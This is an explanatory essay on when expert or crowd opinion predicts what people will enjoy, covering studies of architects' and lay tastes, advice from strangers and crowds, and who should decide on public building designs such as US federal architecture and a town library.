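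A gap between expert and public opinion shows that one can't substitute for the other. If architects love the design for the library's front, that is poor evidence that residents will. A petition against the design also wouldn't do much to show that the architects are wrong to admire it.

To investigate the disagreement, the councillors could ask the historians to show them round the hall. If the councillors notice things they had missed, and like the building better for it, the historians probably do see more. If they notice everything the historians point out and still find the hall dreary, the disagreement is more likely a matter of taste. They could also ask a historian who specialises in another style and has no loyalty to concrete, because that person's praise would be harder to attribute to training.

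The studies suggest different explanations in different fields. Architects and the public mostly seem to interpret the same features differently, as might be expected from architects' professional education. With prose, the trained writers were partly reacting to clichés that the general readers didn't mind. Some of the apparent disagreement about abstract art disappears when people say which painting is better instead of which they would rather look at.

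### Why should designers test a design instead of predicting what people will like?

If the library's architect assures the council that residents will love the front, the architect is predicting other people's reactions. The architect's own taste is relevant only if it helps predict those reactions, and Brown and Gifford's results suggest that it usually won't.

Asking a few residents would probably work much better. In Brown and Gifford's study, two lay people's scores would typically have correlated at only about 0.17. But by the panel formula, a randomly chosen lay person's own scores should have correlated at about 0.38 with the public's average, and the combined scores of ten lay people at about 0.76. The combined forecast of 25 experienced architects correlated at only 0.16. These figures assume that the people asked resemble the public whose reaction the architect wants to know, so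 the architect couldn't just ask ten friends.

Some architects could learn to predict better what lay people will like. The most accurate architects in the study connected a building's qualities with its appeal much as the public did. The least accurate one seemed to think that lay people prefer less original buildings, when they prefer more original ones. An architect who believes this can mistake every complaint about a design for a complaint about its originality. But even the best forecaster did little better than one randomly chosen lay person would have done, and an architect can ask ten lay people in an afternoon.

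A good test would show residents several designs in random order, without the architects' names, and ask each person separately for their opinion before anyone discussed them. To learn whether people will like *using* the building, the town should also let some of them try a full-size desk or find their way round a mock-up of the entrance.

Pictures capture only a first impression. The Conversation cites the Sydney Opera House as a building that people may reassess as they get used to it. If the architect says that residents will come to love the front in time, the council could ask neighbours of the architect's older buildings whether they came to love those.

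The architect's training is still useful. Brown and Gifford think it unlikely that lay people would produce designs that work, and the Bank of China Tower shows that a building can please both groups. The architect might also be right that a front most residents dislike is excellent design. But if the architect claims that residents will like the front, and they dislike it after seeing it, the architect should believe them and draw another one.

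## Whose advice best predicts what you will enjoy?

An architect who wants to know whether residents will like the library's front can ask ten of them. A resident who is thinking of spending winter afternoons in the reading room only wants to know whether she will like it there herself. This is a matter of taste, but she will know the answer within a week or two of going. Until then, a friend, an architecture critic or a stranger who has already read there may be able to predict it better than she can.

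### Can a stranger predict your enjoyment better than you can?

Psychologists call predicting how an experience will make you feel "affective forecasting". Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared two ways of doing it in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In their first experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him. After making her forecast, each woman saw the information she had missed, then met the man and rated the date.

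National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that women's forecasts of how much they would enjoy a date were half as far off when based on a stranger's report instead of a profile. Yet 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them the better forecast. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups also wanted a profile before their next date.

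In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they had. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how each result would make them feel. The other half learned only how one other student had felt on getting the least flattering result. The researchers then gave everybody that result. Students who knew the other student's reaction made prediction errors that were 63% smaller.

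Gilbert's explanation is that people imagine future events badly. They focus on the wrong details and expect their feelings to last longer than they do, while someone who has had the experience doesn't need to imagine it.

However, a profile and a photograph gave the women little information for predicting how much they would enjoy a five-minute conversation. Every woman also knew the stranger's opinion before the date began. If this influenced how much she enjoyed the date, the opinion would look like a better predictor than it was. In the second experiment, everyone received the same mild insult, and when most people react to something in much the same way, one person's reaction is a good guide to another's.

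Gilbert thinks people usually react alike, because nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and winning to losing. This is a good reason to believe a stranger who says the reading room is freezing, but a weaker reason to believe one who says it is charming.

He adds that the other person's experience must be recent, because people remember past happiness poorly. The resident should therefore ask someone who is just leaving the reading room rather than someone who used a similar one last year.

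Most people would rather ask a friend than a stranger. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's reaction is sometimes just as useful, and that a friend's advice about what you would like is sometimes no better than hearing how someone else felt. So it may be worth asking a friend "Did you enjoy it?" as well as "Would I enjoy it?"

### Why averaging several opinions helps

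Suppose you predict that you will enjoy the reading room 8 out of 10, but you end up enjoying it 6 out of 10. Three people who have tried the room rate it 4, 5 and 7. Their average of 5.33 is off by 0.67, while your own prediction is off by 2.

The average does well partly because one person rated the room higher than you eventually will and the other two rated it lower. Squaring the errors shows exactly how much this helps. The three people miss by 2, 1 and 1, so their squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, with an average of 2.00. The variance of their ratings, which is the average squared distance from 5.33, is 1.56. Subtracting one from the other gives the squared error of the crowd's average:

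$$0.44 = 2.00 - 1.56$$

This relationship holds for any set of ratings. The squared error of a crowd's average rating is never larger than the average squared error of its members' ratings, and the more those ratings differ, the bigger the improvement. But this doesn't guarantee that the crowd will predict *your* enjoyment better than you can. The table shows what happens if the three people like such rooms less than you do. Your own squared error is 4 throughout.

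| The crowd's taste | Ratings | Average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to yours | 4, 5, 7 | 5.33 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| One point lower | 3, 4, 6 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| Two points lower | 2, 3, 5 | 3.33 | 8.67 | 1.56 | 7.11 |

If their ratings fall by more than about 1.33 points, you would do better to ignore them. You could also count your own forecast as a fourth opinion. In the bottom row, this would give an average of 4.5, which misses by only 1.5, because your forecast was too high and the others' ratings were too low for you.

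### When does a crowd know your taste?

*The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of when other people's opinions improve predictions of what you will enjoy. The gain depends on how well people can tell what they will like from what they won't, how diverse the crowd is, and how similar its tastes are to yours.

Discrimination is how much of the variation in someone's judgements reflects real differences in liking rather than noise. A metal fan may know at once which metal songs are good but score ambient music almost arbitrarily. If you knew reading rooms well enough for your guesses to be off by only half a point, the first crowd in the table would not help you.

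The other two factors are easier to see over many predictions. Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022), in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, give Müller-Trede and colleagues' formula for the average squared error when one set of ratings predicts another:

$$(M_a - M_y)^2 + (s_a - r s_y)^2 + (1 - r^2)s_y^2$$

*M* is an average rating, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely ratings spread), and *r* is the correlation between the adviser's ratings and yours. *a* stands for the adviser and *y* for you. The first term is large if the adviser is generally more generous or harsher than you. The second is large if the adviser's ratings are too extreme to serve as predictions of yours. The third is the error that remains because your tastes differ.

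Suppose you and your advisers each rate songs 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3 unless the table shows a different value.

| How you predict your rating of each song | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Guess 5 every time | 4.00 |
| Copy one adviser's rating | 5.60 |
| Average ten advisers | 3.08 |
| Average a hundred advisers | 2.83 |
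| Average ten advisers whose ratings correlate with each other at 0.9 | 5.24 |
| Average ten advisers whose ratings have no correlation with yours | 5.48 |

Copying one adviser is worse than guessing 5 every time, even though the adviser's taste is somewhat like yours, because their ratings are too extreme as predictions of yours. If they give a song 9, which is 4 points above their average, your expected rating is only 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points, above your own average. Adjusting every rating this way, so that a 9 becomes a prediction of 6.2, would reduce the average squared error from 5.60 to 3.64.

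Averaging makes most of this adjustment automatically, because ten people rarely all love or hate the same song. In this example, about three quarters of the improvement from using ten advisers instead of one comes from the second term of the formula. Fujisaki and colleagues likewise conclude that crowds help with matters of taste mainly by making predictions less extreme.

The last two rows show why it matters both that advisers differ from each other and that they resemble you. Ten advisers who nearly always agree with each other, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, are hardly better than one, and ten varied advisers who have nothing in common with you are worse than none.

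Müller-Trede and colleagues tested their model in two laboratory studies. In the first, according to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, 108 people listened to many kinds of music and rated each piece for enjoyment and familiarity. In the second, people watched short film extracts and predicted how much they would like the whole films, which they watched and rated a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgements helped predict one person's enjoyment.

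The researchers think that 10 to 15 opinions may be enough if the group has a good mixture of similarity and diversity. This fits the table, where consulting a hundred people brings a small gain. They also think that almost any outside opinion can help with something you barely know, but that for something you know well, it is better to ask people who share your taste.

### Why your closest match may be a coincidence

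*Receiving advice on matters of taste* found that people are strongly drawn to advisers who seem similar to them, though it can be hard to tell who shares your taste. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2018) investigated when following such advisers is a good idea.

They illustrate the problem with Sofia, who is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Her friend Bob gave the same scores as she did to the three other superhero films they have both seen. Bob rates *Batman* 2 out of 5 and *Fantastic Four* 2.5. But her five friends, including Bob, rate *Batman* 3.2 on average and *Fantastic Four* 2.6. Should she follow Bob or the group?

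To find out which approach works better, Analytis and colleagues used ratings of 100 jokes by 14,000 people, on a scale from -10 to +10. Everyone had rated every joke, which is rare in such data. In a computer simulation, they divided the people into communities of 250 and pretended that each person had heard only 5 to 75 of the jokes. They then used the rest of the community's ratings to predict which of two new jokes each person would find funnier. The table describes the main strategies.

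| Strategy | Whose ratings it uses | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Random other | One person picked at random | Right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing |
| Doppelgänger | The one person whose past ratings are most like yours | Almost never the best strategy for anyone |
| Clique | The ten people most like you, averaged | Better than the whole crowd after about 15 jokes |
| Similarity-weighted crowd | Everyone, with more weight on people like you | Better than the whole crowd after about 15 jokes |
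| Similar crowd | Everyone whose past ratings correlate positively with yours, averaged | One of the two best for beginners |
| Whole crowd | Everyone, averaged equally | One of the two best for beginners, but doesn't improve with experience |

One of the last two strategies was best for more than four fifths of people when they had experience with five jokes, but for only a tenth when they had experience with 75. Analytis and colleagues found that even for experienced people, a clique of about 30 predicted better than a clique of ten.

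Beginners do badly with advisers who share their taste because they can't yet identify them. Suppose the other 249 people in your community have tastes unrelated to yours, and everyone's ratings roughly follow a bell curve. After everyone has rated five jokes, you should still expect four or five people's ratings to correlate with yours above 0.9 by chance. After 75 jokes, you should expect only about one person's ratings to correlate with yours above even 0.3. Bob's three matching scores are therefore weak evidence that he shares Sofia's taste. If this is her first superhero binge, she should probably watch *Batman*.

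Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Following the whole crowd is biased, because it treats everyone as having the same taste, but the prediction doesn't depend on which few jokes you have heard. Following your closest match avoids that bias but adds variance, because a different five jokes might have given you a different match. For a beginner, variance usually causes more error than bias.

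When to switch from the whole crowd to a clique of similar advisers depends on how unusual your taste is. The whole crowd correctly predicted more than 70% of choices for people with very mainstream tastes, but did worse than guessing for people whose tastes tended to run opposite to everyone else's. Those people did best with a clique even when they had little experience. Some people with mainstream tastes agreed with almost everyone to about the same degree, so looking for similar advisers never helped them. *Exploring an opinion network for taste prediction* similarly reports that film tastes close to the average were easier to predict from other people's ratings.

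The figure of 15 jokes may not apply to restaurants or novels. The average correlation between two people's joke ratings was only 0.11, and people may agree more about other things. The simulated people also compared exact numerical scores, while Sofia would have to remember roughly how much her friends liked each film. But she might know that Bob hates long fight scenes, which would be more useful to her than his scores. Analytis and colleagues also point out that friends tend to have similar tastes. If Sofia's friends all share her tastes about equally, she has less to gain from working out whose are closest.

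### Should you ask a critic, a friend or a crowd?

If you are new to something and have no reason to think your taste is unusual, the average rating is the best place to start. Ideally it should come from ten or more people who tried it recently and formed their opinions separately. A high average is a good sign, but people can still disagree strongly about a particular book. If you have often disliked what everyone else recommends, you should look sooner for advisers whose taste is like yours.

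A friend's advice is more useful once you have compared opinions on a few dozen films or restaurants, especially if you can now predict some of your disagreements. The friend can also give better advice by considering what other people would like. Fujisaki and colleagues asked 543 adults how much they would like to hang various paintings on their walls, and how much they thought an average person would. The average of each person's two answers predicted other people's ratings better than the person's own preference alone. The same was true when 56 students rated songs. One person's averaged answer was about as helpful as asking 1.9 people for their own opinions of songs, or 1.4 people for their own opinions of paintings. The method helped most when the adviser had unusual taste.

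One advantage critics have over friends, whatever their taste, is that they share many more opinions. A film critic may review hundreds of films a year, so if you read them regularly, you can compare enough of their opinions with your own to learn how well they predict what you will enjoy. A critic you reliably disagree with can also be useful, since their bad reviews may point you to films you will love. Until you have made those comparisons, a critic is another person whose taste may differ from yours, even if they are an excellent judge of films.

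Critics may also be judging something other than how much you will enjoy a wine now. Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, compared professional scores for red Bordeaux with about 85,000 ratings from users of the wine app Vivino. The app's average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.42 with the critics' scores, lower than any critic's mean correlation with the other raters. Kopsacheilis and colleagues attribute part of the gap to critics often tasting these wines from the barrel and judging how good they will become, while amateurs rate how pleasant they are now. The amateurs' ratings rose by about 0.03 stars out of five for each year the wine had aged.

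That increase might partly reflect who keeps wine for a decade, since those people may be more enthusiastic about it. The distinction is still useful to shoppers, even those who think wine is a matter of quality and not of taste. The average amateur rating is probably the better guide to a bottle you'll open tonight. For a case you plan to cellar until 2040, the critic has at least tried to predict how the wine will taste after aging.

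### What if you want your taste to change?

All this advice assumes you want to predict what you will enjoy with roughly your current taste. Someone who wants to learn to love free jazz has a different aim. The general public and the people whose taste is most like theirs would both tell them to avoid it, and would be right that they wouldn't enjoy it at first.

Levinson recommends following ideal critics because the works they love may offer unusually rewarding experiences, and that reason applies here. A critic can suggest where to start and what to listen for. But a critic who has loved free jazz for forty years may not remember what it was like to dislike it, and is poorly placed to predict whether a beginner will ever like it.

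The best person to ask is probably someone who had your taste a year or two ago and then seriously tried to change it. It helps to ask several such people, including some who gave up. Anyone you meet at a free jazz concert is likely to say that learning to like the music was worth the effort, because the people who found it a waste of time don't go.

It also helps to ask people with trained palates whether they still enjoy their old favourites. The trained tasters in Goldstein and colleagues' study rated cheap wine lower than untrained tasters did. If the training caused this, a sommelier course could teach you to enjoy a $50 bottle more and a $5 bottle less, which would leave you worse off if you mostly drink the $5 one.

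## Who should decide on designs that others must live with?

You lose only an evening if you follow a critic's advice and hate the film, but if a town follows an architect's advice and hates its new library, all the residents have to live with it for decades, including those who argued against it. The town therefore needs to know who is entitled to choose a design for everybody, as well as who judges designs well.

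### Does knowing better make someone the boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give someone authority over them. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle the dietitian to choose your meals.

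Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He thinks power over people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who knows better. This objection is especially strong for the library's front, because Nguyen's public licence problem means the residents have no agreed way to pick the better architect.

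They would probably agree about who is qualified to check the roof. But even there, while expertise was a good reason to give engineers the power to stop an unsafe design, that power comes from a building code that legislators passed.

The distinction also limits what residents can claim. They have the right to vote for the duller of two designs, but they may still be choosing badly if they do.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts choose the means

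Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, proposes a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. On this view, citizens remain equals in choosing aims, which matters most. For example, they can decide they want low heating bills without understanding heat pumps.

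In later work, Christiano also describes expertise as a filter. Experts can rule out proposals that rest on discredited theories without choosing among the remaining ones.

Telling an expert what you want and leaving the design to them works well for the library's heating, but less well for its front, because the look of a building is one of the things the town is paying for. Residents who ask for "a handsome front" have told the architect almost nothing, and many of them won't know what they want until they see it. To describe the look precisely enough to rule out everything they would dislike, they would more or less have to design the front themselves.

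Technical choices also limit which looks are possible. The engineer may want a steep roof so that snow slides off, which rules out a flat one. The lighting consultant may want smaller windows on the west side, which rules out the wall of glass. Residents who loved the glass might then decide they would rather keep it and put up with blinds. So the town can't settle all its aims before handing them to the experts, because it discovers some of them only when it learns what it would have to give up.

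An architect can also present a personal aim as technical advice. For example, an architect who says "This site needs a tower" may only be saying so because they would enjoy building one.

### Who leads the design of American federal buildings?

The US government has given opposite answers to this question. In 1962, a committee recommended a policy that gave architects the lead. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, wrote the committee's report. The General Services Administration (GSA), which builds federal courthouses and offices, reproduces the policy in its *Guiding Principles for Federal Architecture*.

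President Trump changed this in December 2020 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Beautiful Federal Civic Architecture* (2020). Two months later, President Biden cancelled it, along with six unrelated measures, in the White House's *Revocation of Certain Presidential Actions* (2021), which did not comment on architecture. Trump returned to the subject on his first day back in office and signed a new order in August 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Making Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (2025).

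| | 1962 principles | 2020 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Design flows "from the architectural profession to the Government" | Architects should serve "their clients, the American people" | Design flows from the government's needs and the people's preferences to the profession |
| Style | No official style, with emphasis on the best "contemporary" thought | Classical and traditional preferred, and classical the default in Washington | The same |
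| Whose advice GSA should seek | Distinguished architects | Future users and the local public | Distinguished architects who practise classical or traditional design |
| Other styles | Variety is worth some extra cost | Allowed, but GSA must notify the President | The same |

All three texts give federal buildings the same aim, in almost the same words, which is to express the "dignity, enterprise, vigor, and stability" of American government. If columns are a means to that end, Christiano's division leaves them to experts, and the 2025 order's claim that classical buildings have a "proven ability" to achieve it should be tested. But if Americans simply want courthouses with columns, the columns are an aim, and citizens are entitled to choose them. Much of the dispute depends on whether people want columns as a means or as an aim, and most people probably want them partly as each.

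The 1962 principles weren't as neutral as their ban on an official style suggests, because "contemporary" architecture then mostly meant modernism. The National Civic Art Society's *Americans' Preferred Architecture for Federal Buildings* (2020) counts only six classical or traditional designs among 78 buildings from Design Excellence, the programme GSA started in 1994. The society campaigns for classical architecture, but even a recount generous to traditional designs would leave them a small minority.

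The 2020 order's best example of what can go wrong is a courthouse in Orlando, Florida. According to the order, judges, court employees and civic leaders opposed a modernist design because they thought it lacked dignity, and GSA built it anyway. Whether or not they had good taste, they were going to work in the building, so GSA needed a better reason for overruling them than the architect's reputation.

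### Are architects part of the general public?

Both orders call for buildings that "command respect from the general public", and both define the general public to exclude artists, architects, engineers, art and architecture critics, people who teach art or architecture, and members of the building industry. The definition also excludes anyone affiliated with a group whose members have money at stake in public building.

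A survey of lay opinion should exclude architects, because Brown and Gifford found that architects' scores for large buildings barely correlated with the public's. Excluding experts makes less sense when deciding whose respect matters. A retired bridge engineer pays taxes and may be called for jury duty, and has as much claim as anyone else to a courthouse that commands respect.

The exclusion also limits the role of experts less than it seems to, because the 2025 order mostly replaces one group of experts with another. Architects still design the buildings, and the order requires GSA to appoint a senior adviser with experience in classical architecture. GSA staff who help select or approve designs must have training or substantial experience in classical or traditional work.

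In 2020, Trump ordered GSA to seek the views of future users and local people before choosing an architect or a style. The 2025 order says GSA paid "little regard" to local input and defines the general public, but it no longer requires anyone to consult them.

### What did the Harris poll measure?

Supporters of the orders often cite an August 2020 Harris Poll survey commissioned by the National Civic Art Society. *Historic Step Forward* (2026), the society's own account of a 2026 spending law, mentions that the society helped draft the 2025 order.

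Harris showed 2,039 adults seven pairs of photographs online. Each pair showed one traditional and one modern federal building, unnamed and in random order. Participants chose the building they would prefer for a courthouse or federal office building.

| Traditional building | Modern building | Chose the traditional one |
|---|---|---|
| National Archives, Washington | Health department headquarters, Washington | 83% |
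| Environmental Protection Agency, Washington | Housing department headquarters, Washington | 81% |
| Courthouse, Louisville | Courthouse, Hammond | 81% |
| Courthouse, Cleveland | Courthouse, Phoenix | 75% |
| Courthouse, Toledo | Federal building, Ogden | 68% |
| Courthouse, Waco | Federal building, Brunswick | 60% |
| Courthouse, Alexandria | Courthouse, Newport News | 58% |

The society's headline was that 72% of Americans prefer traditional design. That number is also the average of the seven percentages, so it seems to be a share of choices rather than of people. Someone who picked the traditional building five times out of seven would fit that figure and might still be happy with an occasional modern courthouse.

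The choice of buildings also affects the result. Three of the modern buildings have plain grey concrete fronts with repetitive windows, and each got less than 20%. Without those three pairs, the average for traditional buildings falls to about 65%. The two most popular modern buildings have red brick or blue-tinted glass.

Even so, the traditional building won every pair. Republicans chose it 73% of the time and Democrats 70%, and people with degrees chose it as often as people whose education ended with high school. The sponsor's interest is a reason to check which buildings it compared, but only very unrepresentative pairings would reverse the result. The society also cites a 2020 study by Jack Nasar, a professor of city planning, whose participants preferred neoclassical courthouses. Nasar suggests that Americans may have learned from experience to see such buildings as good examples of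 courthouses.

People can't tell from a photograph of a courthouse's front whether jurors can find the right courtroom. A national average is also weak evidence of opinion in Phoenix, whose residents may like their own courthouse better than strangers do.

Even if the poll is exactly right, it doesn't follow that every federal building should be traditional. Unlike a town choosing the design of its only library, a government that puts up dozens of buildings can give the minority some of them. If people choose the modern design about 28% of the time, it is hard to defend either building modern ones 92% of the time or never building them. The 1962 committee's willingness to pay extra for variety therefore looks wise, even if GSA didn't deliver it.

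### What do the architects object to?

The American Institute of Architects (AIA), the main professional body, opposed the 2020 order in a press release printed in the magazine *Architect*, and it also opposes the 2025 order. Its *AIA Statement on Federal Architecture Executive Order* argues that the order in effect mandates classical styles, delays projects, raises costs and removes local input.

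The AIA also claims that any other style would need presidential approval. The order only requires GSA to notify the President, giving its reasons, the lifetime costs and a description of the preferred designs it considered. But GSA must do so at least 30 days before it becomes expensive to reject the design, and the President can fire the head of GSA at will, so in practice an official might find it hard to distinguish giving notice from asking for approval.

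The objection about local input is awkward for the American Institute of Architects (AIA), which wants Congress to write the 1962 principles into law. Its *Design Freedom for Federal Architecture* (2026) praises the principles for protecting communities' control, but they don't mention asking residents about a design. They call for attention to regional traditions and cooperation with local agencies on the choice of site, and otherwise tell the government to listen to architects. Each side accuses the other of ignoring local people, but neither side's preferred text requires consulting them.

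The AIA has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on taste: a government shouldn't have an official style. The critic Christopher Hawthorne applies it to the first major design GSA has announced under the 2025 order, a courthouse for Chattanooga, Tennessee. Holland, in *Tear your eyes away from the ballroom*, a CNN report from June 2026, quotes him calling the design "handsome", but he objects to the government dictating a style and thinks the building conveys nothing except who is in the White House. Kevin Murphy, an art historian, finds it intimidating and reminiscent of 1930s fascist classicism. Justin Shubow, who runs the National Civic Art Society, answers that many judges "want a courthouse that looks like a courthouse".

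The design has square columns and resembles the 1930s courthouse it will replace. GSA plans seven courtrooms in the building, and the district's chief judge has welcomed the design. Estlund's distinction helps here because whether people like the building need not determine whether they think an elected president has the right to choose its style.

GSA told CNN that six current projects fall under the order. One of them is a courthouse in Hartford, Connecticut, whose design is due in April 2027. In February 2026, Trump signed a spending law with an accompanying statement that encourages, but doesn't require, GSA to use classical and traditional styles. Members of Congress have introduced rival bills to turn either the order or the 1962 principles into law. Any that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Until one passes, the next president can undo the order without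 Congress, as Biden did.

### Do people come to love buildings they hated?

Architects can reply to polls like Harris's that a building may stand for a century, so today's majority is choosing for people who have no vote. If 4% of a town's residents die or move away each year, only about 29% of the people who chose the library will still be there after 30 years. Architects can also reply that people may dislike a strange building at first and grow fond of it later.

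In 1981, a jury of architects, sculptors and other designers chose Maya Lin's sunken black wall for the Vietnam Veterans Memorial in Washington from more than 1,400 anonymous entries. One veteran called it a "black gash of shame", and opponents forced the addition of a statue of three soldiers. In 2007, the memorial came tenth in a Harris Interactive poll of Americans' favourite buildings for the American Institute of Architects.

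The jury had seen something in Lin's drawings that her opponents missed. But visiting the memorial probably helped change people's minds, along with time. Visitors find a friend's name on the wall and touch it, which no drawing could let them do. The memorial's angriest critics also may not have been typical of the public.

The Eiffel Tower is also famous as a design that people came to like, but it is a weaker case for deferring to architects because the artistic establishment opposed it at first too. Charles Garnier, the architect of the Paris Opera, signed a protest against it in 1887.

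The US housing department's concrete headquarters, designed by Marcel Breuer and opened in 1968, counts against the idea that the public always comes to like a building eventually. GSA calls it an "outstanding Modern achievement", according to the New York Post's *Trump's right Americans deserve nice public buildings even if elites sneer* (2020), an article by the National Civic Art Society's leader. After 52 years, it got 19% in the Harris poll. But the poll is a poor test of whether familiarity changes opinion, because most of the people who saw the photograph had probably never been near the building, and the department's staff would be better people to ask.

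The famous cases of people coming to like a building they once hated are also a biased sample. Towns tend to demolish the buildings that people go on hating, and few writers cover the ones that people merely stopped noticing. GSA reviewed its own buildings from the 1950s to the 1970s and found a handful exceptional, such as Mies van der Rohe's Federal Center in Chicago. It concluded that most were not, and that they were unlikely ever to qualify for the National Register of Historic Places.

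An architect who predicts that residents will come to love a building's front might be right, but such predictions usually aren't reliable enough to justify overruling the residents. Architects don't speak for the residents of 2070 either, since their profession's taste changed completely between 1930 and 1950, as Alexander pointed out.

Experts have a better claim to decide when they foresee how people will use a building. An experienced library architect knows that a pretty staircase will be noisy and that white stone by the entrance will be grey in five years. Residents looking at a drawing seldom think of these things, and they will regret their choice if nobody tells them.

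Residents pay for the building and can't avoid it, while the architect can add it to a portfolio and move on to a project in another town. Residents therefore suffer most from a mistake, though that doesn't make their taste better than the architect's.

### How could the town choose its library?

The town could give each group the part of the decision that suits it:

1. The council asks residents what they want from a library and publishes a list of aims and a budget.
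2. Several architects submit designs. Engineers, cost estimators and accessibility specialists exclude any that are unsafe, unaffordable or unworkable, and publish their reasons. They may not exclude a design because they find it ugly.
3. Librarians, parents with pushchairs, wheelchair users and other future users try out full-size mock-ups of the desks and the entrance. The architects fix what they can.
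4. Architects and critics publish signed opinions of the designs that are left, and point out what they think residents should look at.
5. Residents vote by ranking the designs.

Ranking matters if there are more than two designs. Suppose 40% of voters like a glass front best, 35% like one front with columns, and 25% like another, and everyone who likes columns would prefer either columned front to glass. If each person could vote for only one design, glass would win. With rankings, the least popular design drops out and its supporters' votes move to the other columned front, which wins with 60%.

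Experts keep a lot of power under this procedure. If all the architects who enter went to the same school, residents may be choosing among three versions of one idea. The council can invite a wider range of firms, much as the 2025 order directs GSA to recruit classical architects and bring several of their designs to the final round, but whoever decides what counts as a wide range also has some of that power.

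Engineers can also use the word "unworkable" too loosely. One who hates columns could exaggerate their cost, and few residents would be able to tell. Publishing the reasons helps mainly because a rival engineer can check them.

The vote has its own problems. Perhaps 15% of residents will take part, and they may be the ones with the most time or the strongest feelings. Most will judge from pictures, which favour a striking front over a comfortable reading room. Architects may submit safe designs that they think will win, and some of the best may not enter. Hawthorne has heard anecdotes of firms avoiding federal work since the 2025 order, and a public vote could deter firms too. A jury of designers chose Lin's wall, and voters in 1981 might well have rejected it.

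Mock-ups also cost money that a small town might better spend on books. The town could instead mark out the rooms with tape on a school gym floor, which would at least show parents how far the children's section is from the door.

Future residents get no say in the design, but the council can leave them some choice. It can ask each architect what it would cost to change the front in thirty years and, if two designs are nearly tied, could pick the one that would cost less to alter. Replacing timber panels, for example, might cost a small fraction of what it takes to replace a concrete wall that holds up the roof.
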